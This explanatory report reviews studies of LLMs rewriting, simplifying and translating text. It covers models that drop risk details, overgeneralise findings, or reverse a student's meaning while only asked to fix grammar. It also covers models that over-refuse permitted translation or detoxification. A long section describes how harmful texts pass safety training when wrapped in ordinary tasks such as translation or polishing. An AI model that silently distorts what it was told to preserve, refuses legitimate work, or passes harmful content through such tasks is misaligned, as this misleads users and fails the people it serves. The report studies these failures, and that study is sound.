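A simplified text can mention every risk and still say too little about each. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to rewrite liver surgery consent forms from seven South Korean hospitals for a first-year middle-school pupil while keeping all essential information. The average form shrank from 1,487 words to 1,113, and its sentences became much shorter.

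Seven specialists in liver surgery scored the forms before and after. The average score for the description of risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92, while the score for benefits barely changed, from 2.14 to 2.07. The fall in the risk score was just short of statistical significance in a simple before-and-after comparison (*p* = 0.06), but significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between hospitals and between evaluators (*p* = 0.01). The result is only suggestive, because there were just seven forms and one of them improved.

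In the form whose risk score fell furthest, ChatGPT-4o generally kept the list of complications, including liver failure, but often cut how severe they could be, what might follow from them and how doctors would treat them. A reviewer who checked only whether the form mentioned liver failure would have passed it.

The largest study of generalisation concerns summaries of scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

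- described a whole category of people or things without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective")
- put a past result into the present tense
- turned a finding into a recommendation

One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and added the word "safe".

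Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20% had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how often the summaries had one, first after a simple request and then after a request that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

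Across the models tested, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, but they did not test this. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. In summaries of full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined as for the specialists who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

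These percentages measure departures from the source text, many of which are harmless. Changing "coffee did not cause more extra heartbeats" to "coffee does not cause more extra heartbeats" counts as a generalisation, but the new version may well be true. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, though newer ones may have the same tendency. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated general scientific claims higher than both laypeople and experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting science while people disfavoured them.

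The danger of shortening a warning depends on which words are removed. Suppose a leaflet describes a medicine as "safe for adults with healthy kidneys". Shortening this to "safe for adults" would reassure adults with kidney problems, whom the original wording excluded.

### Commands that become suggestions

A user who asks for a grammar check probably expects the meaning to stay the same. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the essays under several instructions, including to make only minimal edits and to correct only the grammar, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

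All three models changed the essays more than the students had, and in a similar direction. In general revisions, they used 37% to 54% more positive words and 17% to 53% more words associated with trust. They also used 24% to 38% more negative words, so the essays became more emotional as well as more positive. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of each kind of word by less than 5%.

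One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku produced a smooth sentence that reversed the student's reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed, but dropped "perhaps" and added a hopeful clause about reaping the advantages.

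An ordinary grammar check may change an essay less than this test suggests. The researchers also gave the models an expert's feedback on each essay, which could include requests for changes of substance and so conflict with an instruction to correct only grammar. However, the emotional changes were even larger when the researchers left the feedback out.

A formal tone can weaken a warning as much as a friendly tone can. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Cutting them from the leaflet might produce "Medical advice is recommended in cases of skin discolouration" (also a constructed example), which is no longer an instruction to the reader.

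Rewriting also often removes hedges such as "may" and "possibly". *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts from machine-learning conferences before and after LLMs came into wide use. Hedging words fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" stayed level. This is consistent with LLMs removing hedges from authors' drafts, but it is a correlation, and other changes in the field could have contributed.

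Removing a hedge can strengthen a warning or weaken it. Changing "this medicine may damage your liver" to "this medicine damages your liver" overstates the risk, while changing "this medicine appears safe in pregnancy" to "this medicine is safe in pregnancy" overstates the safety, and a reader could come to harm. A tool could also keep the same number of hedges but move them to the wrong sentences. None of these studies counted how often a tool turned "do not" into "try not to", which would be the most direct test of whether tools soften a warning's tone.

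### Whether a clearer warning can protect more than a complete one

A shorter warning could protect more people even though it contains less, because more of them may read it to the end. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality*, a study of consent forms in plastic surgery, cites evidence that people are less likely to finish reading a form longer than 1,250 words.

A trial with human editors partly supports this. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave 334 US adults one of three consent forms for the same stroke-prevention study. The original had 7,080 words, and the two plainer versions had 3,941 and 1,376. Readers then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

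| Form | Average score | Named the drug's most common risk |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 65.7% | 31.1% |
| Medium | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| Short | 69.3% | 57.3% |

Fewer than a third of readers of the complete form could name the most common risk. The medium form did best overall, which suggests that plain wording, tables and moderate length help more than extreme brevity. But whether readers can name the most common risk is weak evidence of whether they know about rare and serious ones, which a tool is most likely to cut when it shortens a text.

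In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues asked 48 trained patient actors in Germany to read, in random order, a hospital discharge letter and a version that GPT-4 had rewritten for patients. The actors were then asked to report safety points such as medication changes and warning symptoms. They missed 34.8% of the points with the original letter and 24.3% with GPT-4's version. The improvement was largest for medicines and modest for preventing complications.

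However, GPT-4 had dropped five of the 72 safety points from its letters, and the comparison left these out for both versions. Since nobody could learn them from the rewritten letter, counting them as missed raises its share of points missed to about 30%. The original's share stays at about 35% if its readers would have missed those five as often as the others. The rewritten letter still does better, but by half as much.

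According to the same figures, readers picked up about 65% of the points in the original and 76% of those that GPT-4 kept. A rewritten letter would therefore have to keep at least roughly 86% of the safety points (0.65 ÷ 0.76) for readers to understand as many on average as they did from the original. GPT-4 kept 93%. But an average counts all points equally, and a patient could lose more from one omitted emergency symptom than she gains from understanding several points about her diet.

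Other studies also find better comprehension, though results vary. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, adults recruited online had a median comprehension score of 4 with a GPT-4 letter and 2 with a conventional one. For medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 with the GPT-4 letter and 3 with the conventional one. The researchers assigned people to letters by whether their age was odd or even, so the groups were not truly random. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients’ perception and comprehension* (2026), a randomised trial with 133 patients in Croatia, compared ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical evidence with plain-language summaries by Cochrane, a research network. It found no overall difference in comprehension, but the tool had less to add because people had already simplified the Cochrane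 summaries.

People's sense of how well they understand a warning is a poor substitute for these measures. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* describes two randomised experiments in which simplified explanations of health apps made people feel that they understood more. The researchers left for later work the question of whether participants knew more. A weakened warning such as "go easy on the tablets" could score well on perceived understanding because it is easy to understand.

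### Instructions that name what must survive

General requests for fidelity have not worked well. Oh and colleagues asked for all essential information but got weaker descriptions of risk. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, asking for accuracy made most models generalise more. A request to keep what is "essential" still leaves the choice of what to keep to the tool, and that choice causes the problems in selection.

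A better instruction for the leaflet would tell the tool to keep every number, unit, time limit and "do not", every symptom that means the reader should get help, and every word that conveys urgency. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this. It had models answer doctors' questions from hospital guidelines, and one instruction told the model to copy the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and to include any safety-critical information. Clinicians reviewed 96 answers and found major omissions in 16.7%. One answer about pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, left out the medicine that protects the patient's stomach during treatment.

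That instruction required both safety and brevity, and it named a category ("safety-critical") rather than particular items. Listing exact doses and symptoms might work better, but these studies did not test that.

Giving the model less text at a time may also help. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, GPT-4o simplified 20 heart patients' summaries both whole and one segment at a time. Experts agreed that the simplified summary was complete in 78% of ratings for the whole-text method and 92% for the segment method. The segment method scored slightly lower on correctness, at 80% against 85%, and each figure is based on only 60 ratings.

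### Locked passages

A product can also keep the model from changing the warning. Before sending the leaflet to the model, the software replaces the warning with a marker. The model rewrites everything else, and the software then puts the original warning back. If the marker is missing from the output, the software can reject the whole result.

Ive and colleagues tested a related method. They numbered the lines of each guideline and had the model return only the numbers of the relevant lines. Software then assembled the answer from those lines, so the model could not change the wording. Clinicians found no major omissions in 96 answers, though with so few answers the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The answers averaged 109 words, compared with 45 for the "smallest set" instruction, and 6.2% contained major additions that the question did not need. The guidelines were short,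 averaging 746 words. On much longer ones, a method that began with a draft answer usually recovered more of the relevant content.

Both methods required exact wording, but only the "smallest set" instruction led to major omissions. Requiring exact wording therefore protects a warning from being generalised or changed in tone, but not from being left out. An editing tool would have to guarantee both that the locked passage stays in the text and that its wording does not change.

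Locking also has drawbacks. Someone has to mark the passages, and a badly written warning stays badly written. The surrounding text can also weaken a locked warning. A leaflet that opens with "a gentle medicine you can rely on all day" (an invented example) makes a limit of four tablets seem less serious, even if the limit itself is unchanged. Ive and colleagues studied question answering, and there appears to be no published test of locked warnings in a rewriting tool.

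### Claim-by-claim comparison

Another approach is to let the model rewrite the warning and then check the result. The checker splits the source text into single claims and looks for each one in the output. The leaflet line contains at least six: the four-tablet limit, the 24-hour period, yellow skin, the instruction to stop, the instruction to call a doctor, and "at once". "It's best to go easy on the tablets" would fail the check because it contains none of them.

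Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, built such a checker at Google. One Gemini model simplified texts, a second compared claims, a third scored readability, and a fourth used the scores to improve the instructions over 824 rounds. The team then tested the simplifier with 4,563 people and 31 texts. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. For biomedical articles, the gain was 14.6 percentage points.

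The trial compared simplified texts with originals, so it does not show how much the checker contributed. The scoring would also need to change for warnings. A claim that disappeared entirely added 2 error points, and an invented falsehood added 4. The system divided the error points by 10 and subtracted them from a readability score of 1 to 10, so a one-point gain in readability made up for the loss of five claims. This may be reasonable for an encyclopaedia article, but in a medicine leaflet a single missing claim should be enough to reject the rewrite.

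A system can also use the checker's findings to repair the simplified text. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that finds and restores information lost in simplification, and reports that this significantly improved the texts. It also cites an earlier finding that about 21% of ChatGPT's simplifications of medical text omitted key facts.

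### Tracked changes

Tracked changes show the user what the tool deleted and added. They suit rewriting better than translation because the clinic worker can read both versions of a rewritten text. They may also be her main check, since the US requirement for human review described earlier covers machine translation but not rewriting within English.

There appears to be no published test of whether tracked changes help people notice a weakened warning, but the essay study gives reason to doubt that they do. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far each revision changed the mix of words, on a scale where 0 means no change. The students' own revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the least of the three models, averaged 0.476 in general revisions, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions were above 0.7. With so much of the page marked as changed, a user could easily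 miss a change from "do not" to "try not to".

A tool could instead highlight only changes to numbers, negations, time limits and words such as "must" and "at once". Software can find most of these without a language model. The tool would flag the missing "at once" in a friendly rewrite of the leaflet, but it could not determine whether "a day" means the same as "24 hours". The clinic worker would still have to know why the difference matters.

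## How disallowed text passes through an ordinary request

Safety training mostly teaches a model to judge the request, so the model may translate the extremist pamphlet without judging the pamphlet itself. "Translate this pamphlet" is a harmless request, even though the text is harmful. A model that judged only requests would therefore translate the pamphlet, but it would refuse "Rewrite this leaflet so that patients ignore the limit" (an invented example), where the request is harmful and the original text is not. If it judged only content, it would sabotage the leaflet and refuse to translate the pamphlet, both for a recruiter who wants to post it and for a prosecutor who needs it in English.

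Researchers disagree about which requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues, who ran the most detailed test of this gap, class "Polish the given context" as harmless whatever the context is. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) classes rephrasing as potentially harmful in itself, because a request to rewrite a call for bombing civilians "persuasively" is a request for better propaganda. Much editing falls between the two. For example, a user who asks only for spelling corrections to a pamphlet calling for such bombing still gets a more persuasive pamphlet.

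A dedicated translation system makes neither judgement. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that LLMs often refuse to translate unsafe text, while conventional services such as Google Cloud's typically translate it. The researchers were preparing data to teach a model to refuse harmful requests in another language, and they therefore sent all the unsafe examples, about 5% of the data, to Google's service.

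### Nine ordinary tasks and 1,357 harmful texts

To get a large supply of harmful text, Chu and colleagues used an uncensored model, one trained to comply with any request, to write harmful questions in ten categories. They kept 50 questions per category and had the model write five answers to each. OpenAI's Moderation model, a classifier that flags content in the same ten categories, marked 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful. Two people checked 400 of these and agreed that all were harmful. The texts averaged about 311 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is less than a page.

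The categories cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with separate ones for threats, instructions, stated intent and graphic detail. None covers weapons manuals, although the paper uses a translation of nuclear bomb instructions to illustrate the problem. The team also left out child sexual abuse material.

The researchers then paired each text with nine tasks, making 12,213 prompts, and gave them to nine models. The Moderation model labelled each of the roughly 110,000 responses as harmful or harmless. To check its labels, two people classified 600 responses, and its labels matched theirs on about 81%.

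The harmful response rate for a task is the number of texts that led to a harmful response divided by the total number of texts, here 1,357. If a model produced harmful translations of 679 texts, its rate for translation would be 679/1,357, or about 0.50.

A second measure counts how many of the nine tasks led to a harmful response for each text. If a model translated and summarised the pamphlet but refused the other seven tasks, the pamphlet would score 2.

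### Results by task

The table gives the average harmful response rate across the nine models.

| Task | What the model had to do | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate the text into traditional Chinese | 0.512 |
| Summarising | Write a detailed summary in bullet points | 0.400 |
| Explanation | Explain the text with examples | 0.352 |
| Story writing | Write a story based on the text | 0.325 |
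| Polishing | Polish the text | 0.319 |
| Extension | Complete and extend the text | 0.268 |
| Dissemination | Suggest how to spread each point to the public | 0.145 |
| Style writing | Write posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's style | 0.095 |
| Topic writing | Write posts about the same group on the text's topic | 0.071 |

At the average rate, a model would produce harmful translations of about 695 of the 1,357 texts. Chu and colleagues found that models were more likely to return harmful content when a task depended more on the supplied text. Translation, summarising and polishing, which mostly reuse the text, averaged a rate of 0.41. Explanation, story writing and extension, which also draw on what the model already knows, averaged 0.32, and the remaining three tasks averaged 0.10.

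Polishing doesn't fit the pattern well, because its rate is lower than the rates for explanation and story writing. Models may have refused polishing requests more often, or they may have toned the text down as they edited it, and the rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

The team also had another model score how closely each harmful response followed the source text, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Harmful translations, summaries and polished versions averaged more than 4.9, so nearly all the harm in them was already in the source text.

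### Results by category

The next table uses the second measure, the number of tasks out of nine that led to a harmful response to a text.

| Category | Texts | Average of nine models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 93 | 4.81 | 3.61 | 6.42 |
| Sexual content | 220 | 3.52 | 3.70 | 2.84 |
| Violence | 108 | 3.35 | 1.62 | 7.25 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 136 | 2.98 | 3.03 | 2.85 |
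| Threatening harassment | 46 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 4.57 |
| Self-harm, general | 219 | 2.02 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 225 | 1.99 | 0.82 | 2.94 |
| Harassment | 53 | 1.76 | 1.11 | 3.08 |
| Threatening hate | 163 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 2.29 |
| Hate | 94 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1.38 |

GPT-5.2 (December 2025) is much newer than GPT-4 Turbo, but its overall harmful response rate was higher, at 0.355 compared with 0.217. Chu and colleagues conclude that updating a model does not necessarily make it safer in this respect.

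Texts in the violence and graphic violence categories make up only 15% of the total but account for about half of the extra harmful responses. OpenAI's violence category includes any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". That description also fits war reports and crime novels, which a developer could reasonably want a model to translate.

Returning instructions for self-harm is harder to defend in that way, and these texts account for another 27% of the increase. GPT-5.2 returned harmful text for them on an average of 2.94 of the nine tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's model from about the same time, did so on 0.61, so a model can be capable without having a high figure.

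The overall averages also depend on which texts the classifier flagged. The three self-harm categories contain 43% of the texts, while threatening harassment contains 3%. A collection of mostly violent propaganda would have given GPT-5.2 a much higher rate.

### Results by model, and some inconsistencies

Both measures are based on the same harmful responses, grouped by task in one and by text in the other, so one can be used to check the other. If a model gives *H* harmful responses in all, the average number per text is *H*/1,357 and the average rate over the nine tasks is *H*/(9 × 1,357), so the number per text must be nine times the rate.

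| Model | Average harmful response rate | Rate × 9 | Reported number per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.448 | 4.032 | 4.035 |
| Qwen3 | 0.438 | 3.942 | 3.942 |
| Vicuna | 0.432 | 3.888 | 3.868 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.389 | 3.501 | 3.498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.355 | 3.195 | 3.195 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 1.953 | 1.905 |
| Gemma | 0.118 | 1.062 | 1.061 |
| Llama 2 | 0.087 | 0.783 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3 | 0.043 | 0.387 | 0.178 |

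The figures for five models agree to within rounding, and those for Vicuna and GPT-4 Turbo are close. The figures for Meta's two Llama models do not match. Llama 3's rate implies 0.387 harmful responses per text, more than twice the 0.178 the paper reports.

The lower figure is probably correct. Averaging Llama 3's results by category, weighted by the number of texts in each, gives 0.178 again. The nine task averages also add up to 2.487, which is closer to the mean of the reported numbers per text (2.485) than to the mean that the rates imply (2.527). If so, Llama 3's true rate is about 0.020, or about 242 harmful responses out of 12,213. Llama 3 has the lowest rate of the nine models with either figure.

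Chu and colleagues' discussion and table also disagree about the highest translation rate. The discussion gives it as 0.796, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the table shows 0.956 for Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. The table's figure is right, since Qwen3's nine task rates add up to exactly the 3.942 reported for it. Qwen3 therefore produced harmful translations of about 1,297 of the 1,357 texts.

According to the paper, style writing and topic writing stayed below 0.01 for every model except Vicuna, but its table gives style-writing rates of 0.112 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.414 for Gemini 3 Pro. One caption still refers to six models, so some sentences may have been written before the newest three were added. That would not explain the discrepancy for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is one of the older models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote harmful new posts about the invented ethnic group for about two in five harmful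 texts. This is a different fault from passing text through, because the task asked for new content.

### What the rates measure

In this experiment, a faithful translation would almost always count as harmful, because the Moderation model that judged the outputs had also flagged every source text. A perfect translator would therefore score close to 1. The translation rate shows roughly how often a model translates harmful text at all, not whether the translation is more harmful than the original. Whether a product should treat such a translation as a failure depends on its rules for user-supplied text.

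A score below 1 is also hard to interpret, because a harmless label does not always mean that the model refused. The model may have softened the text or replaced slurs with asterisks. The people who checked the labels saw responses in which a model declined to translate the original but offered a "more polite version" that was still harmful. If the polite version had been mild enough, it would have been labelled harmless and counted as a success, even though it would have misled a content moderator who relied on it to judge the original post.

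The classifier disagreed with people on about 19% of the responses they checked. If it was wrong equally often about translations, and always in the same direction, the true average for translation could be as low as about 0.32 or as high as about 0.70. Some of the errors probably cancel out, so the real uncertainty should be smaller.

The classifier judged the translations in Chinese and the other responses mostly in English. The 81% agreement covers all the tasks together, so it doesn't show how accurate the classifier was on Chinese. A follow-up experiment suggests that it missed some hateful output. People labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's translations of the 94 hate texts and judged practically all of them harmful. In the main experiment, the classifier found only 1.32 harmful responses per hate text from GPT-3.5 Turbo across all nine tasks. If translation accounted for one of these, the other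 eight tasks would have produced just 0.32 between them, which seems very low for the model with the highest overall rate. Hate may rank last in the category table partly because the classifier is worse at recognising it. The experiment tested translation only into Chinese, so the rate for translation into French could be different.

Because the texts were synthetic, Chu and colleagues tested whether real ones would give the same results. They had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the web forum 4chan, and 184 remained harmful after rewriting. GPT-5.2 gave an average of 3.27 harmful responses to each real post and 3.20 to each rewritten one, and the other models' results were similarly close. This is good evidence that machine-written phrasing made little difference. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of documents, such as a two-page pamphlet or a bundle of police exhibits.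 The researchers accept that real requests may differ in tone, length, context and intent, and advise caution about the absolute rates.

The averages also combine older and newer models. The three newest, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3, had an average harmful response rate of 0.39 over all nine tasks, compared with 0.22 for the other six models. On translation alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.614 and Qwen3 0.956, both above the average of 0.512.

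OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, but no one appears to have published a run of this experiment on them. Maskey and colleagues provide limited evidence from another newer model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, which is later than any model Chu and colleagues tested, to classify other models' responses as answers or refusals, and some of these classifications failed for safety reasons. Classifying a response is a harmless request, so the harmful text itself must have caused the failures. It is unclear whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, and these few failures don't show how often the model would translate a pamphlet.

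### Why safety training leaves this gap

Chu and colleagues looked for an explanation in public training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of safety training, people compare pairs of responses and developers adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. The researchers read 500 samples from hh-rlhf, a dataset of such comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, and found none that resembled a translation request. Data like this would give a model many examples of refusing harmful questions, but few or none of refusing to process a harmful document.

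If translation cases made up 0.6% of the dataset, a sample of 500 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Such cases are therefore probably rare in the dataset, but not necessarily absent. The larger uncertainty is whether an old public dataset resembles the data companies used to train GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

Disallowed text also passes through because safety training concentrates on stopping models from producing harmful content from their own knowledge. Chu and colleagues tested this with the 94 hate texts by asking models to write posts about a fictional character, using either the supplied text alone or the text together with the model's own knowledge. Restricting models to the supplied text raised the harmful response rate by 0.319 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.234 for Vicuna, 0.128 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.085 for Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced nothing harmful in either condition.

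The researchers infer that models screen their own knowledge more strictly than the user's text. A simpler explanation may be that a model allowed to use its own knowledge can fill the post with harmless material, while one told to use only a hateful text has little else to write about. Responses did follow the supplied text much less closely when models could use their own knowledge, so this dilution could account for at least some of the difference.

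Chu and colleagues also suggest that developers may relax checks on content to make models more useful. They note that among three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the higher a version placed in a public ranking of chatbot quality, the riskier it was. This is weak evidence, because three versions would line up this way by chance one time in six. The Llama models showed the opposite pattern, since Llama 3 was newer and more capable than Llama 2 but had a lower harmful response rate.

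If missing examples cause the gap, adding them should help narrow it. Fu, Xiao and colleagues had already tried this with two early Llama models in *Cross-Task Defense* (2024). They paired harmful documents with ordinary tasks such as summarising and translating, wrote a refusal for each pair, and mixed these examples with 20,000 harmless ones.

The training worked, but carried over only partly from one task to another. After 500 examples of refusing to summarise harmful documents, Llama 2 still processed 38% of harmful documents on four other tasks. After 500 examples of refusing to translate, it processed 54%. With only ten examples of either kind, it had processed about 93%. The models seem to have learned both about harmful documents in general and about the particular task they practised on.

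Training on 500 refusal examples also made the first Llama model refuse about 30% of harmless documents from a safety dataset and about 80% of ordinary news articles. Llama 2 still handled nearly all of both. Depending on the model, refusal examples can therefore teach it to recognise harmful documents or merely to refuse more documents of any kind.

Length can widen the gap further, because a model that has learned to refuse a short harmful text may still process a long one. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built training examples averaging 40,900 tokens, or very roughly 30,000 words. Some combined a harmless document with a harmful question, and others contained a document that was partly or wholly harmful. Training on these examples improved models' safety on long documents more than training on short safety examples together with ordinary long documents did. This was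 true even when the short examples used the same questions and safe answers without the documents.

### When models do judge the text

Some models are more likely to refuse when a larger share of the text is hateful. In another of Chu and colleagues' experiments, people checked translations of passages that mixed hateful text with harmless text. As the hateful share rose from 10% to 100%, the harmful response rate fell by between 0.289 and 0.489 for Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refused at any proportion. Refusing less often when little of the text is hateful could be sensible for a news article that quotes a line from the pamphlet, but it also means that a harmful passage is easier to miss in a long document. When Chu and colleagues told models to check the text for safety before translating it, refusals became much more common, which suggests that the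 models could often recognise the harm but did not check for it unprompted.

Judging content can also lead a model to refuse a request that would reduce harm. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful posts while keeping their meaning. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the set of posts. These rates include responses that rewrote the post but added a moral lecture, so outright refusals were less common.

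The more toxic a post was, the more likely it was to be refused, while swear words made less difference. Posts that mentioned nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the data as a whole, posts about religion 1.49 times, and posts about gender and sex 0.81 times. A moderation team using such a tool would find it least reliable for posts that target particular kinds of victim. A version of Qwen3 had the lowest refusal rate, 2.7%. The same model family translated almost everything in Chu and colleagues' experiment.

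Maskey and colleagues count errors in the opposite way from Chu and colleagues. They treat translation as a legitimate task whatever the text contains, so they count a refusal to translate a question about making a toxic gas as an error. By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrongly refused 18 of 49 translation requests (36.7%). A slightly older version had a low harmful response rate in Chu and colleagues' experiment and came out safest. The same tendency to refuse probably explains both results.

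The same model refused only 3 of 186 requests (1.6%) to label each word in a text as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The difference is large, though the comparison is approximate because the sets of texts were not identical. The difference makes some sense, because a French translation of a dangerous text is as usable as the original, while a list of labeled words seems like a grammar exercise even though it also repeats every word.

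Maskey and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers. From the activity in the first layer, they could tell with 80% accuracy which of five tasks the model had received, and by the sixth layer accuracy was 99%. This is partly to be expected, because all the prompts for a task began with the same words. The wrongly refused requests also stayed grouped with other requests for the same task instead of forming a separate group with the harmful requests. This second result is more informative, and it fits the idea that a model first identifies the task and only later decides whether something in the text should stop it from going ahead.

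Further training can remove the second step. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta used Llama 3.1 8B to translate social media posts into English so that an English classifier could check them for toxicity. The model refused to translate some posts, so some of the toxic ones never reached the classifier. After the team trained the model further on translation examples, it refused less often in every language tested.

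People checked a sample of the apparent refusals in five languages and found that the retrained model had translated every one. The samples were small, sometimes only ten posts, and some of the apparent refusals were not refusals at all. In Levantine Arabic, only 40% were genuine. Even so, training an LLM to translate better can also make it behave more like a dedicated translation system, which would translate the pamphlet for a recruiter as well as the posts for a moderator.

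## Propaganda and suicide notes that users had translated or edited

People have used AI tools to translate propaganda and edit suicide notes, but few cases are public and the evidence varies in quality. In the strongest case, journalists read the chat log. Other cases rest on a relative's account, a researcher's report, or a lawsuit whose claims the company disputes. Some claims about terrorists describe only what they could do with a translation tool.

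### Translated and reworked propaganda

In the case closest to the extremist pamphlet, a supporter of the Islamic State used an open-source AI tool to spread English translations of the group's propaganda. A researcher described the case for GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. The report covers one person and doesn't show how common the practice is. Open-source tools are hard to safeguard because users may be able to run them on their own computers, where no company filters the text.

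Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, writes of "growing evidence" that extremists have used AI to translate manifestos into various languages, though he considers most malicious uses still exploratory. There is also evidence that extremists intend to use AI for propaganda. The Islamic State's Khorasan branch (ISKP) advises readers of its English-language magazine to use chatbots for research and propaganda but not to give them sensitive information, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The group had earlier been sceptical of such technology.

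Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI* reports that the organisation had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist spaces, which it called a fraction of what was online. The figure does not show how many were translations. Any such count probably misses many of them, because AI-translated text is often harder to recognise as AI output than an AI-generated image is.

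Reports on the wider network of Islamic State supporters cover both altered old material and new material. In *Coordinating Through Chaos*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Ayad (2026) and his team tracked supporters' accounts on seven services, including Facebook, TikTok and Telegram, according to 404 Media. Supporters altered old content to suit new platforms and used AI to create new videos of dead leaders. Because these videos are new content, counting them would overstate the role of translation and editing.

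ADF (2026), a magazine on African security, reports that Tech Against Terrorism also lists "automated multilingual translation" as a risk, because terrorists could publish a message in many languages at once and overwhelm the people trying to detect it. The risk is plausible, but the list does not document a case.

### Whether ordinary translation would have done the same

Islamic State supporters had an organised translation effort before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. GNET describes Fursan al-Tarjuma, an alliance of pro-Islamic State media outlets. Its largest member, ISKP's propaganda arm, has helped ISKP publish in more languages than any other branch since the height of the caliphate in Iraq and Syria. English translations by another outlet were appearing in ISKP's magazine by November 2022. The translators did not need a chatbot, though they may have used dedicated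 translation systems.

In an interview summarised by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Ayad explains that supporters can now use AI tools to turn news bulletins into audio. A UN counter-terrorism body warns that generative AI can quickly adapt propaganda for men, women, girls and boys, Nanjappa (2026) reports in *AI helps Islamic State, Al-Qaeda draw women, children into larger radicalised ecosystem*. The table compares these uses with ordinary translation.

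| What AI can add | Would ordinary translation have done the same? |
|---|---|
| Languages | Mostly. Volunteers already translated propaganda, and dedicated translation systems typically translate harmful text. |
| Speed | Partly. A dedicated system is fast, but a person would have to adapt the result for each audience. |
| Voice | No. Turning text into audio takes a speaker or speech software. |
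| Polish and tone | No. This takes an editor or an LLM. |

Polish is the hardest of these additions to document, because a corrected text looks like the work of a careful writer.

Researchers mostly agree that AI has so far done more to improve existing propaganda work than to create new kinds. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, says groups have adopted AI relatively slowly and experimented with it mainly to improve what they already did. Ayad says much of AI's effect is "enabling what's already there". Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower barriers to propaganda and recruitment but not to transform terrorism overnight.

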